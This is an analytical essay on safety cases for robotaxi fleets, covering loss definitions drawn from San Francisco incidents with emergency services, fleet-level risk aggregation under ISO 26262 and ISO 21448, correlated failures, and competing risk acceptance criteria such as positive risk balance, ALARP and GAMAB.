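Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the city's gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation first. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the company acknowledged, in a passage quoted by the law-school research centre Stanford CIS, that a spike in requests had created a backlog and delayed some responses. Waiting for confirmation is careful behaviour for one car, but hundreds of cars waiting at once block the street. According to the Stanford commentary, some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis.

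On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for the fireworks. News Anyway reports that Waymo cars got stuck in the gridlock, blocked travel lanes and trapped shuttles carrying thousands of people trying to leave. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state to make robotaxi companies prove, before they deploy at scale, that they can clear disabled cars quickly, reroute during emergencies, share live data with local agencies and withstand surges in traffic.

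### The same incidents under three lists

In August 2023, a Cruise robotaxi entered a junction on a green light and collided with a fire truck that was apparently on its way to an emergency. An ambulance took away the robotaxi's passenger, whose injuries the company believed were not severe (Fortune, 2023).

| Incident | Injury only | UL 4600 | Koopman and Widen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a fire truck, August 2023 | Loss | Loss | Loss |
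| Car runs over fire hoses, 9 May 2023 | No loss | Loss | Loss |
| Car blocks Engine 2 for over eight minutes, 7 June 2023 | Loss only if the delay harmed someone | Loss only if the delay harmed someone or let a fire do more damage | Loss |
| Robotaxis stall in the power cut, 20 December 2025 | As for Engine 2 | As for Engine 2 | Loss |
| Robotaxis trap shuttles after the fireworks, 4 July 2026 | Loss only if someone came to harm | Loss only if it led to harm or damage | Loss |

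UL 4600 counts damaged hoses as a loss, which the injury-only list does not, but it still counts a blocked fire engine only if there is proof that the delay caused harm.

A careful team can partly make up for an injury-only list of losses. Hazard analysis covers harm that could happen, so engineers can still include harm to a patient whose ambulance is delayed and design the car to get out of the way. The narrow list is a bigger problem after release. None of the fire department's incidents led to a proven injury, so a maker that counted only injuries could review dozens of such reports without recording a loss, and the first loss it recorded might be a death.

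### What regulators have begun to count

On 8 July 2026, Jonathan Morrison, the head of the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, wrote to the developers of driverless systems that the agency had found a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders over several months. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. He called this a "functional insufficiency" and said that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases" (NHTSA, 2026).

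ISO 21448's term "functional insufficiency" applies even when nothing has broken, so a maker cannot answer that the car worked as designed. Morrison did not need a new definition of loss either. He argued that lives are at stake when a crew answers a call, which fits the second entry on the list. This supports keeping the old vocabulary, at least for emergency services, though the support is weaker in the case of the trapped shuttles.

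The letter has limited force. It identifies no company and sets no performance standard (Mondaq, 2026). It also gives no number of incidents, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the pattern is. Figures are lacking partly because NHTSA's standing order requires companies to report crashes, which does not cover a car that blocks an ambulance without touching it. However, the agency reserves the right to consider other incidents when it looks for defects.

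California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) went further in rules it adopted in April 2026, which define a "vehicle immobilization". This occurs when a driverless vehicle stops in an active travel lane and cannot continue, so that someone has to retrieve it or drive it, either at the scene or remotely. Manufacturers must report these events, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

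The definition makes counting easy because nobody has to decide whether a stop did any harm. But staff retrieved cars by hand at least 63 times during the power cut, about 4% of nearly 1,600 stoppages. Unless people drove away many of the other cars, the definition would leave out most of the stoppages, including any that kept a fire truck waiting. It also leaves out a car that runs over a hose and keeps going.

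The same rules are inconsistent about what counts as a loss. They describe the minimal risk condition as a way to reduce the risk of a crash, and a car that stops outside a fire station meets that description. They define an emergency as a threat to life, health, property or essential public services, but the safety case only has to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk of "accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The last phrase covers a patient in a stuck ambulance but not obviously an empty warehouse that burns down because a fire engine was late, although makers must also describe how their cars interact with first responders.

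A new state law, SB 1246, fills some of these gaps. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), makers will have to send a technician immediately after a crash or other incident, or when emergency officials ask for one. If a whole fleet fails in a way that could impede emergency crews, makers must tell local authorities where the cars are. They must also give the state quarterly data on obstructions and requests from emergency officials, as well as on immobilizations. Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, argued for the bill on behalf of California's cities, on the grounds that existing law did not require companies to help at the scene, so the job could fall to local crews.

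Cities will be able to sue for up to $10,000 per vehicle when a robotaxi blocks first responders during an emergency for more than 30 minutes, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). Thirty minutes is a very long time at a fire, and neither the car that shut in Engine 2 for eight minutes nor the one in the way of the ladders would have incurred a penalty under this clause. A team that defined loss by this penalty would miss nearly every blockage of known duration in the 2023 reports, so the reporting duties are a better guide.

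### Whether a longer list makes cars safer

One objection to the broad list is that it draws attention away from deaths. Engineers have limited time, and working on trapped shuttles leaves them less of it for protecting pedestrians. Morrison's letter told developers to focus their resources on first responders immediately, which presumably meant taking engineers off other work.

Koopman and Widen reply that a team can give some kinds of loss a very low severity. This works only if the team doesn't add the different kinds together. Suppose it scored a death at 1,000 points and a two-minute stoppage at one. The stoppages from the power cut alone would then count for more than one and a half deaths, and a maker could improve its score more by preventing stoppages than by saving a life. It is safer to keep a separate total for each kind of loss, with a limit on each.

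Low ratings can also hide a pattern, as Koopman and Widen recognise. No single case of a blocked fire engine in the 2023 reports looks like a disaster, but 74 incidents in one city, 11 of them around one poor district, would worry a fire chief. So somebody has to review the low-rated entries together from time to time.

Makers can also object that they do not control remote effects. How a fire ends depends on the building, the crew, the water supply and the rest of the traffic. A disputed case from 14 August 2023 shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility. Two Cruise cars had stopped in the right-hand lanes of a four-lane street where a driver had hit a pedestrian. The pedestrian died in hospital, and a fire department report said the cars had delayed the ambulance and contributed to the poor outcome, according to Popular Science's *Self-driving taxis blocked an ambulance and the patient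 died*. Cruise denied that its cars had done so. TechSpot mentions that a police vehicle in another lane also had to move before the ambulance could leave. The fire department issued an update on 12 September, and an editor's note in Strong Towns' *San Francisco’s “Robo-Taxis” Are Causing More Than Headaches* describes the allegation as rescinded.

Nobody should cite that death as one that robotaxis caused, but the case doesn't show that blocking an ambulance is harmless either. Waiting for proof that its cars caused a death before acting is a poor standard for a manufacturer. Under Koopman and Widen's definition, a loss counts regardless of who was to blame. For remote effects, as for fire engines, they propose rules for the car's own behaviour instead of a full analysis of the traffic system.

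California already has such rules for operators. Since July 2026, a remote worker has had to answer the emergency line within 30 seconds. When officials send a message closing off an area, the maker must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. A maker can test whether it meets both limits without estimating how any fire will end.

Rules also have weaknesses. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) criticized an earlier version of the bill for imposing rigid prescriptions instead of performance-based standards. A rule can also fail in the conditions that make it necessary. According to Axios, the December power cut took down mobile networks as well as traffic lights. A car that has lost its connection cannot receive an order to leave, so the maker needs a second rule for that case.

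Congestion is partly a service problem, but it can also affect safety. A passenger who gets home an hour late has had bad service, and Waymo's reply to Lurie's letter largely treated congestion that way, citing the big events it had supported and the millions of rides it had provided in the city. But a blocked lane that only annoys people at six o'clock can delay an ambulance five minutes later, and the car's software can't predict when that will happen.

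The phrase "negative societal externalities" is too broad to settle what counts as a loss. Taken literally, it covers engine noise, litter and the lost income of taxi drivers, and a safety case that tried to deal with all of them would never be finished. Koopman and Widen use a narrower test when they discuss real incidents, each of which some stakeholders saw as a safety issue because it could lead to harm directly or indirectly. A team could use that test to decide which losses to list. Trapped shuttles would qualify, because a crowd that cannot leave is in danger if somebody collapses or a fire starts. The team could leave ordinary slow journeys, which would fail the test, to the people who run the service.

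### Riders who would have taken the bus

The hardest case on Koopman and Widen's list is a shift of passengers from buses and trains to robotaxis, which involves no incident. Car travel is far more dangerous than public transport, so such a shift could increase deaths even if every car drives well. Lost fares could also weaken bus services and push more people into cars.

Suppose that in some city, car travel kills four people per billion passenger-kilometres and public transport kills 0.2. Robotaxis are twice as safe as other cars, at two deaths per billion, and carry a billion passenger-kilometres a year. If all their riders would otherwise have gone by car, the robotaxis save two lives a year. If 70% would have taken public transport, the robotaxis raise annual deaths from about 1.3 to two. They increase deaths overall once a little over half of their riders come from public transport.

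These deaths would count as losses even on an injury-only list. But there is no hazard, because no car malfunctions, breaks a rule or gets in anyone's way. An engineer cannot write a rule of behaviour that would prevent the deaths, which depend on fares, routes and how good the buses are. Koopman and Widen say the effect could happen but do not estimate its size.

Leaving out the harm caused when riders switch from buses to robotaxis would let the maker claim to save lives by comparing robotaxis only with human-driven cars. Listing that harm in the safety case as a loss the car must prevent would make the engineers answerable for the city's transport policy. It is probably more workable to list the loss, make the city or the state responsible for limiting it, and have the maker supply figures on which forms of transport its riders switched from. The safety case should then make no claim about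 total deaths that ignores those figures. A maker that sets its fares to undercut the bus would find it harder to argue that the loss is somebody else's responsibility.

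## Estimating the risk of a whole fleet

Once a team has listed the losses, it has to estimate how often its vehicles will cause each one. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate hazards one at a time, but the risks add up across every hazard and every car in a city, so a fleet can hurt people every year even if each risk is tiny.

### Rating one hazard

ISO 26262 uses a table to turn severity, exposure and controllability into an integrity level, but adding the three class numbers gives the same result. Severity goes up to S3, exposure to E4 and controllability to C3, the hardest to control. A total of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

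Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW assessed a system that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In one example with illustrative numbers, a car has stopped partly across the lane, and the automated car has to notice it in time after the vehicle ahead steers round it. They assume that this happens once in 50 hours, that a car that does not react always crashes, and that one crash in ten is fatal. A system that never reacted would therefore cause one death every 500 hours. To meet a limit of one death per billion hours, the system may fail in only one encounter in two million.

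This event is rated S3, E2 and C3, which add up to 8, so it gets only level B. That level does not specify how often the system may miss the stopped car.

Exposure ratings are also based on a private driver's habits. The standard's guidance describes E2 as a situation that most drivers encounter a few times a year. Somebody who drives 300 hours a year would encounter a once-in-50-hours event about six times, which fits E2. A robotaxi that drives 12 hours a day would encounter the same event about every four days, which fits E3 and raises the level to C.

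### Controllability with nobody at the wheel

ISO (2018) defines controllability as the ability to avoid harm through "the timely reactions of the persons involved", who can include passengers and people near the vehicle. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary et al., 2026) quotes the definition as if it covered only the driver. Under the actual wording, a manufacturer could claim a lenient controllability rating for an empty car, but only by relying on pedestrians to get out of the way.

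Analysts usually assume the worst case for controllability. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) expects the controllability rating to rise generally to C3, the worst class, once the car no longer needs constant supervision. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) points out that this is expensive because parts carried over from human-driven cars inherit stricter requirements. For an event rated S3 and E4, going from C1 to C3 raises the ASIL from B to D, so engineers may have to reanalyse a brake controller that was adequate before.

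Another answer is to count the car's own reactions among those that can avert harm, as Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) propose in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*. Shinde and colleagues propose replacing the driver's skill with two measures. *Predictability* is how well people outside the car can anticipate what it will do. *Transferability* is the car's ability to hand over to a fallback system and reach a minimal risk condition before a failure becomes dangerous.

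They grade transferability from T0 (best) to T3, using the lower end of the confidence range for the success rate. They then compare the grade designers claim with the grade the evidence supports on particular roads. For instance, designers might claim T1 because the car can pull over reliably. But on streets where parked cars fill the kerb, tests might support only T2, because the car has to stop in its lane. The designers must then qualify their claim, test further or keep the car off those streets.

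That comparison seems valuable, but Shinde and colleagues also suggest using transferability in the integrity rating, which is risky. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard as if the system had no internal safety mechanisms, so that the rating shows how dependable those mechanisms must be. If a good fallback lowered the rating, engineers could develop that fallback less carefully. It is probably better to rate the hazard C3 and present transferability as evidence in the safety case.

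### Adding the hazards up

Suppose a team identifies 2,000 hazards and accepts each one because it causes a severe injury only once in 10 billion hours of driving, a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Together, the hazards cause 2 × 10⁻⁷ severe injuries per hour. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 12 hours a day, covers about 13 million hours a year. In that fleet, any one hazard would cause a severe injury about once in 760 years, but all 2,000 together would cause between two and three every year.

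Werling and colleagues use an invented rate of 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours (1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour) for human drivers in traffic jams. The team accepts each hazard at about a 1,500th of that rate, but the car is still less safe overall than a human driver.

ISO 26262 does not require this sum. ISO 21448 comes closer by encouraging makers to set a numerical limit on harm. But Putze and colleagues point out that its worked example uses the entire limit to derive the tolerable rate of a single hazardous behaviour. If engineers did this for ten behaviours, the total harm could reach ten times the limit.

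Putze and colleagues consider an automated car driving behind a truck with ice on its roof. The car might follow too closely, or swerve badly when the ice falls, and either mistake can injure the same passenger. They therefore add up the probability of harm over every combination of triggering condition, behaviour and hazardous event. The sum is an upper bound because it counts an injury twice if two combinations occur together. They also warn that exposure depends on the car as well as the roads, since a car whose route planner prefers motorways will spend more time behind trucks.

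BMW's top-down method sets a limit for the whole system and gives each hazard a share, which the team can adjust as test results come in. Some hazards need no measures. Werling and colleagues estimate that a tree falling between the car and the vehicle ahead would cause 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries per hour even if the car did nothing, and they accept that risk. It is only 0.4% of the rate they use for human drivers, but accepting 250 such risks would add up to that full rate.

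Engineers can also set a separate risk limit for each type and severity of accident. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) does this with a "Quantitative Risk Norm", which sets a minimum average time between accidents of each kind. A fall in minor injuries then can't make up for a rise in severe ones. Deciding how high any of these limits should be is a separate step.

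### Hazards too rare to find

Adding up the risk from each hazard counts only the hazards that somebody has listed. A car might have ten common hazards that each occur once per million miles, and 10,000 rare ones that each occur once per ten billion miles. Together, the common hazards cause ten events per million miles and the rare ones cause one. Fixing all ten common hazards would remove 91% of the events, but would leave one per million miles from hazards that the team has probably never seen.

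More driving reduces the risk only slowly. A billion miles would reveal about 950 of the 10,000 rare hazards, and fixing all of those would lower the rate from 1 to about 0.9 per million miles. The 3,000 cars would need almost seven years to drive a billion miles if each drove 50,000 miles a year. Meanwhile the fleet would have about 150 of these events a year, nearly all different.

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, illustrates the heavy-tail argument with two vehicles that both meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. One has 100 kinds of surprise, and a billion miles of testing reveals each about ten times. The other has 100,000 kinds, and the same testing reveals 1% of them. Fixing those increases the average distance between surprises to only 1.01 million miles. Both vehicles start with the same record, so a maker can't tell from the record alone how much good further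 testing will do.

It is less certain whether real roads are like the second case, and Koopman's slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". The number of hazards depends partly on how one counts them. A mattress, a ladder and a dead deer are three hazards for software that must recognise each object, but only one for a car that brakes for anything solid in its path. A general defence like this can deal with thousands of different rare objects.

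It helps less when the difficulty is working out what a scene means. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign with a construction worker holding up a stop sign on a pole. The car should drive on after the pedestrian has crossed, but it has to wait for the worker to turn the sign. Any decent set of training data contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain them in this combination.

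A maker can get some idea of its own tail of rare incidents from its incident records. Under the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is roughly the share of past incidents that were the only one of their kind. If 120 of 150 incidents were one-offs, that chance would be about 80%. The estimate depends on how finely the maker sorts its incidents, but if the share falls from year to year under the same sorting, testing is probably covering more of the kinds of incident that occur.

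Fixes for known hazards may also fail. Koopman cites a March 2026 news report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. In the example with ten common hazards, a single failed fix would double the remaining rate. Koopman doubts that training will solve the heavy-tail problem in the foreseeable future and expects robotaxis to keep relying on remote staff for the cases they cannot handle. Remote support fails if too many cars need help at once.

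### Cars that fail together

Suppose each of the 3,000 cars stops in traffic once in 1,000 days. If the stops are random and unrelated, the city has about three stops a day. Suppose instead that all the stops have a single trigger, such as a fault in the software the cars share, and that it occurs once in 1,000 days.

| | Unrelated stops | One shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of stops per day | 3 | 3 |
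| An ordinary day | Two to four stops | No stops |
| The worst day in 1,000 | About 10 stops | 3,000 stops |
| Time for 20 crews to clear the worst day, at an hour per car | 1 hour | 150 hours |

A maker that reported only the average would describe these two fleets identically.

Real fleets fall somewhere in between, as San Francisco's power cut of December 2025 showed. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, point out that putting the same computer driver in every car lets the whole fleet improve together but also fail together. Human drivers rarely all make the same mistake at once, but a defective update or an overloaded phone network could cause a cluster of severe crashes, which a forecast that assumed random, independent failures would not account for.

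ISO 26262 defines a *common cause failure* as one in which a single event or root cause makes two or more elements of an item fail. An item is normally a system in one vehicle, so the definition doesn't cover two cars that fail for the same reason.

Dependence between failures can also make the risk estimate for a single car wrong. Werling and colleagues describe a car that brakes if at least two of its three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, one sensor never misses the pedestrian, another misses once and the third misses twice. If the sensors fail independently, the car fails about once in 90,000 encounters, and showing this takes about a hundredth of the data that testing the complete car would need. But if something such as heavy spray blinds all three sensors in one encounter in 10,000, the car fails about ten times as often, and there is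 a 90% chance that the 1,000 test encounters include no such case.

The old definition of risk is still usable. A team can list "the whole fleet stops at once" as a separate event, estimate its probability and give it a high severity. But a method that starts from the hazards of one vehicle does not prompt the team to look for such events.

### Adding importance to stakeholders

Koopman and Widen's proposed definition of risk covers patterns of losses and replaces severity with importance to stakeholders. In their notes, they add that importance need not grow in proportion to the number of losses, and they explicitly include correlated losses, inequitable patterns and failures to act on an emerging trend.

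A fire chief might apply this definition to the 3,000 cars. Suppose she considers ten stopped cars on one day a hundred times as bad as one, because each blocks the way round the others, and so weights each day by the square of the number of stops. Unrelated stops then score an average of 12 a day (nine from squaring the average of three, plus three for the variation around it). The shared trigger scores nine million once in 1,000 days, or an average of 9,000 a day. By her weighting, the fleet with the shared trigger is 750 times as risky, but if she gave every stop the same weight, both fleets would score three a day.

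The result therefore depends almost entirely on whose weighting is used, which the definition does not specify. The maker's operations manager would probably choose a more lenient weighting than the fire chief. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) names physical wellbeing and mobility as values that need balancing before society will accept automated vehicles. A blind passenger may weigh them differently from somebody who lives on a street where the cars get stuck.

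Importance is also hard to measure. Researchers around the world score injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6, so two teams looking at the same crash should reach similar scores. No comparable scale exists for the importance of a blocked street or an unfair pattern of collisions. A team could ask people to choose between imagined outcomes, but the answers would depend on whom it asked, and one widely reported accident could change them.

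The definition also mixes estimates with values. If a figure for risk includes importance and doubles within a year, a reviewer cannot tell whether the cars got worse or the public became more worried. Severity also involves value judgments, since ISO 26262 puts one death and ten deaths in the same class, S3, but those judgments are published in a table before the analysis begins.

Another difficulty is that the notes allow a consequence to be an overriding concern whatever its probability. Because probability then plays no part, the requirement would be clearer as a safety constraint.

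A team can avoid most of these problems by working in two steps. Engineers first estimate how often each loss and each pattern will occur, and who will suffer it. Stakeholders then assign the weights, with a record of who chose each one. Critics can then challenge an estimate without reopening the argument about values. The proposed definition permits this separation but does not require it.

### When nobody knows the failure rate well

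Neither ISO 26262's definition of risk nor the proposed one accounts for how much evidence supports a probability. Suppose one learned pedestrian detector, A, missed nobody in 1,000 test encounters, and another, B, missed 1,000 people in a million. The method that Werling and colleagues use for their sensors gives both an estimated miss rate of about one in 1,000, so with the same severity they have the same risk. But B's true miss rate is very likely between one in 1,070 and one in 940, while A's could be anywhere from close to zero to one in 330.

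Werling and colleagues distinguish *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is chance variation such as whether a pedestrian steps out, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. They consider the exact boundary unimportant because probabilities can express both. That is right for the average, but the distinction matters in a fleet. Chance variation evens out across 3,000 cars, but an error in the estimate does not, because every car has the same detector. If A really misses one pedestrian in 330, the whole fleet has that miss rate from the first day.

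ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives are those of the organisation. A robotaxi company could follow the standard while managing mainly the risks to its revenue, so the definition is too loose for a safety case. *Risk Management Core* compares its own process with ISO 31000 but recommends that developers of automated driving keep closely to ISO Guide 51, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm.

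Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger in Norway, has a definition of risk that is more useful to a safety engineer. He defines it as the consequences of an activity together with the uncertainty about them. Probability is one way to describe that uncertainty, and a full description also covers how strong the knowledge behind the probability is. Knowledge is weak if the data are scarce or unreliable, the assumptions are crude, the experts disagree or nobody understands the phenomenon well.

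For detector A, the team would report the estimate of one in 1,000 and rate the knowledge behind it as weak. It would also state what the estimate assumes, for example that the 1,000 test encounters resemble those on the city's streets at night and in rain, and work out what happens if an assumption is wrong. A reviewer could then find the weakest assumption, which the probability alone would not show.

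A team cannot add up 2,000 grades of "weak", and two experts may grade the same evidence differently. A regulator also cannot tell from a grade whether to let the cars onto the road. A range is more convenient for a sum over the fleet, because the team can put one in 330 into the calculation and check whether the total still meets its limit. However, a range covers only the errors that its statistical model allows for. If none of the 1,000 encounters involved a person pushing a bicycle, the range may be badly wrong for such people, and a reviewer would learn of the gap only from the written account of the assumptions.

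## Setting the limits of acceptable risk

To decide whether to release a fleet of cars, a team needs an estimate of the fleet's risk and a rule for deciding how much risk is too much. The safety case needs to include this rule, called an acceptance criterion. Engineers can choose from several criteria, some borrowed from railways and factories, and the same car can pass one and fail another.

Designs A and B from the discussion of constraints are a useful test case. In a region of two million people, human drivers kill 100 people a year, 20 of them pedestrians. Replacing all the human drivers with design A would reduce total deaths to 50 a year but increase pedestrian deaths to 40. Design B would reduce total deaths to 60 and pedestrian deaths to 18.

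### Comparing the car with what it replaces

The usual source for positive risk balance is the 2017 report of Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving. Under its rules, the state may license automated driving only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving. If it meets that condition, risks that no technology can remove are not a reason to forbid it. Design A passes because 50 deaths are fewer than 100.

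A team can tighten the criterion by applying it to each level of injury. In BMW's traffic-jam example, Werling and colleagues assume that human drivers cause 10 deaths, 140 severe injuries and 750 slight ones per billion hours. The automated system must stay below 10 deaths, below 150 deaths and severe injuries together, and below 900 casualties of any kind. A system with five deaths and 1,000 slight injuries would fail the last limit. This version still doesn't account for who gets hurt, so it would not detect design A's effect on pedestrians.

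The comparison can also credit the wrong technology. Koopman and Widen describe a "risk subsidy", in which new cars have both automatic emergency braking and a computer driver. Suppose the old cars kill 100 people, and the new cars would kill 80 with human drivers but kill 90 with the computer driver. The maker can claim a 10% improvement, although its computer driver kills more people than human drivers would in the same cars. A fair baseline uses human drivers in similar cars, on similar roads and in similar weather.

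French railway engineers use a related principle called GAMAB, for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "at least as good overall". *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines it more strictly than the name suggests, requiring a new system to exceed the safety and performance of existing or previous ones. Design A also passes this test, because the test compares overall safety. GAMAB differs from positive risk balance once automated cars are on the road. If design A were in service and a rival proposed design B, B would still be safer than human drivers, but it would fail GAMAB because it would kill ten more people a year than A. GAMAB prevents overall safety from declining, but here it would also block the design that is better for pedestrians.

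Britain sets a higher standard for automated vehicles than average human driving. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer with these vehicles than without them. Average driving is less safe than careful and competent driving because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If the region would have 70 deaths a year with everybody driving carefully and competently, a design that resulted in 80 deaths a year would have a positive risk balance but fall short of the British standard. Designs A and B would both meet the standard on total deaths.

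### Limits that do not depend on a comparison

ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and the definition includes no numerical threshold. According to Koopman and Widen, the factors used in the US to judge whether a risk is unreasonable include how useful the product is, how severe and likely the harm is, and whether a safer design is feasible. In practice, regulators apply this test to one dangerous feature at a time, usually after complaints or crashes. Design A would probably fail if investigators could trace the pedestrian deaths to a common fault, but it might pass if the deaths had dozens of unrelated causes.

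In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman illustrates that gap with a hypothetical city where every automated car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. The cars miss subtle warnings and rely too much on their quick reactions, but nobody can find a specific defect that would justify a recall. The roads could become more dangerous than they are today, because most drivers now are older and make allowances for the young ones.

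The main British criterion for workplace and industrial risk is that it be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A company must adopt every further safety measure unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This test comes from a 1949 court ruling about the death of a coal miner. Suppose the region has a million cars and better sensors would prevent 20 of design A's pedestrian deaths each year. At £40 per car per year, the sensors would cost £2 million per death prevented, and the maker would have to fit them. At £400, they would cost £20 million per death prevented. The maker could argue that this was grossly disproportionate, and if this argument succeeded, design A would pass with 40 pedestrian deaths a year.

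ALARP can be stricter than absence of unreasonable risk, because it requires a maker to keep improving an already tolerable car if the cost is reasonable. Koopman and Widen warn that it may also be too lax for new technology. If nobody yet knows a practicable way to make a learned pedestrian detector more reliable, the lowest practicable risk may still be higher than the public would accept. British regulators limit this problem by setting a level of risk above which cost does not excuse a failure to reduce it. For the public, the Health and Safety Executive sets this limit at one death per 10,000 people a year. Design A's pedestrian deaths come to one per 50,000 inhabitants, well within that limit.

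Railway engineers also use an absolute criterion called *minimum endogenous mortality*. It starts from the background death rate of the safest age group, children between 5 and 15, which is two per 10,000 a year in the European railway standard EN 50126. A new system may add at most a twentieth of that, or one death per 100,000 people a year. In a region of two million people, the limit is 20 deaths a year. Design A exceeds this limit, but human driving kills five times as many people as the limit allows. A regulator who applied the criterion strictly would reject Design A even though it would save 50 lives a year compared with human driving.

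The answer also depends on the size of the fleet. Design A would stay within the limit until it handled 40% of the region's traffic. If three makers each counted only their own cars, all three could meet the limit while their fleets together killed 50 people. A safety case that uses this criterion therefore has to define what the "system" includes when it counts deaths.

| Criterion | What the design must do | Design A: 50 deaths, 40 of them pedestrians | Design B: 60 deaths, 18 of them pedestrians |
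|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of unreasonable risk | Pose no risk that society would find unacceptable | Open to interpretation; likely to fail if the deaths share a cause | Probably passes |
| Positive risk balance | Cause less total harm than human drivers | Passes | Passes |
| ALARP | Include every safety measure that is not grossly disproportionate in cost | Fails if a £40 fix exists, may pass if it costs £400 | Depends on what further measures cost |
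| GAMAB | Be at least as safe overall as existing systems | Passes | Passes, unless A is already in service |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | Add no more than one death per 100,000 people a year | Fails above 40% of traffic | Fails above a third of traffic |
| Careful and competent driver, on total deaths | Be at least as safe as such drivers | Passes | Passes |
| Two constraints together | Reduce total deaths and make no group worse off | Fails | Passes |

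Only the pair of constraints reliably rules out design A because of what it does to pedestrians.

### Risk moved from one group to another

Koopman and Widen call a shift like design A's *risk transfer*. They cite a 2020 report for the European Commission, which recommended that no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls. They would monitor groups such as road workers and people with darker skin. Risk can also shift from future road users to current ones when a company tests immature cars on public roads to make future travel safer.

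A limit on risk transfer should apply to a group's own risk rather than its share of all deaths. Suppose a design cut pedestrian deaths from 20 to 10 and all other deaths from 80 to 5. Pedestrians would then make up two-thirds of the dead instead of a fifth, even though walking had become twice as safe. A limit on their share of deaths would block this design for no good reason. Pedestrian risk should preferably be measured per kilometre walked, so that extra deaths caused by more walking are not mistaken for the effect of worse driving.

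The German commission is best known for positive risk balance, but it also makes much of the case against relying on totals alone. It puts the protection of individuals ahead of "all other utilitarian considerations" and wants cars to pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. It argues that programming a car to minimise the number of victims in an unavoidable crash could be justified if the programming reduced the risk to every road user "in equal measure", much as vaccination is in everyone's interest when nobody yet knows who will suffer a side effect.

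The commission was writing about single crashes, not fleet statistics. If a team extended the argument to fleets, design A would fail. Design B would also fail under a literal reading, because it reduces pedestrian deaths by 10% and other deaths by almost half. Requiring that no group become worse off is more workable than requiring equal gains.

The commission also held that people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who have no part in them. Koopman and Widen turn this into a rule that engineers could implement. Once the software predicts that the vehicle will hurt somebody, it may try to reduce the harm, but it may not choose a manoeuvre that endangers anyone who was not already in danger. A car heading for a tree would not be allowed to swerve into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. They admit that the rule may lead to more deaths in some crashes and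 defend it as a simple policy for rare events.

### Several limits at once

Koopman and Widen propose making positive risk balance one of several constraints, all of which a car must meet. In his later essay, Koopman calls this "satisficing", a term he borrows from the social scientist Herbert Simon for choosing an option that is good enough in every required respect over one that is best in a single respect. Under this approach, if a car meets every constraint, the fact that it could be better is not a sufficient reason to hold it back.

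The essay adds to the six criteria that Koopman and Widen published earlier. A car should avoid crashes as well as a competent commercial driver would, even when somebody else is at fault, and it should do nothing for which a human driver could lose their licence. Koopman also says automated cars should not increase the risk of the transport system as a whole, for example by adding traffic or drawing people away from buses. One reader objected that some of the extra journeys would be ones people could not otherwise make, and that society does not ban every trip that adds risk. That seems right, and it makes this constraint the hardest to express as a numerical limit.

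Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in early 2022 because their software allowed rolling stops. Even if rolling stops prevented 100 injuries a year in rear-end collisions and caused only 20 at junctions, they would violate a constraint to obey traffic law. Positive risk balance would allow them because total injuries would fall. Koopman and Widen argue that courts do not offset guilt with good outcomes, and that a person who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". A manufacturer that thinks a stop sign does more harm than good should lobby to change the law.

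Human drivers often roll through stop signs, which weakens the argument a little. A rigid rule could also be dangerous if it prevented a car from crossing a solid line to let an ambulance past. Koopman allows for this by accepting deviations that a reasonable driver would make in unusual circumstances. A feature that routinely rolls through stop signs would not qualify.

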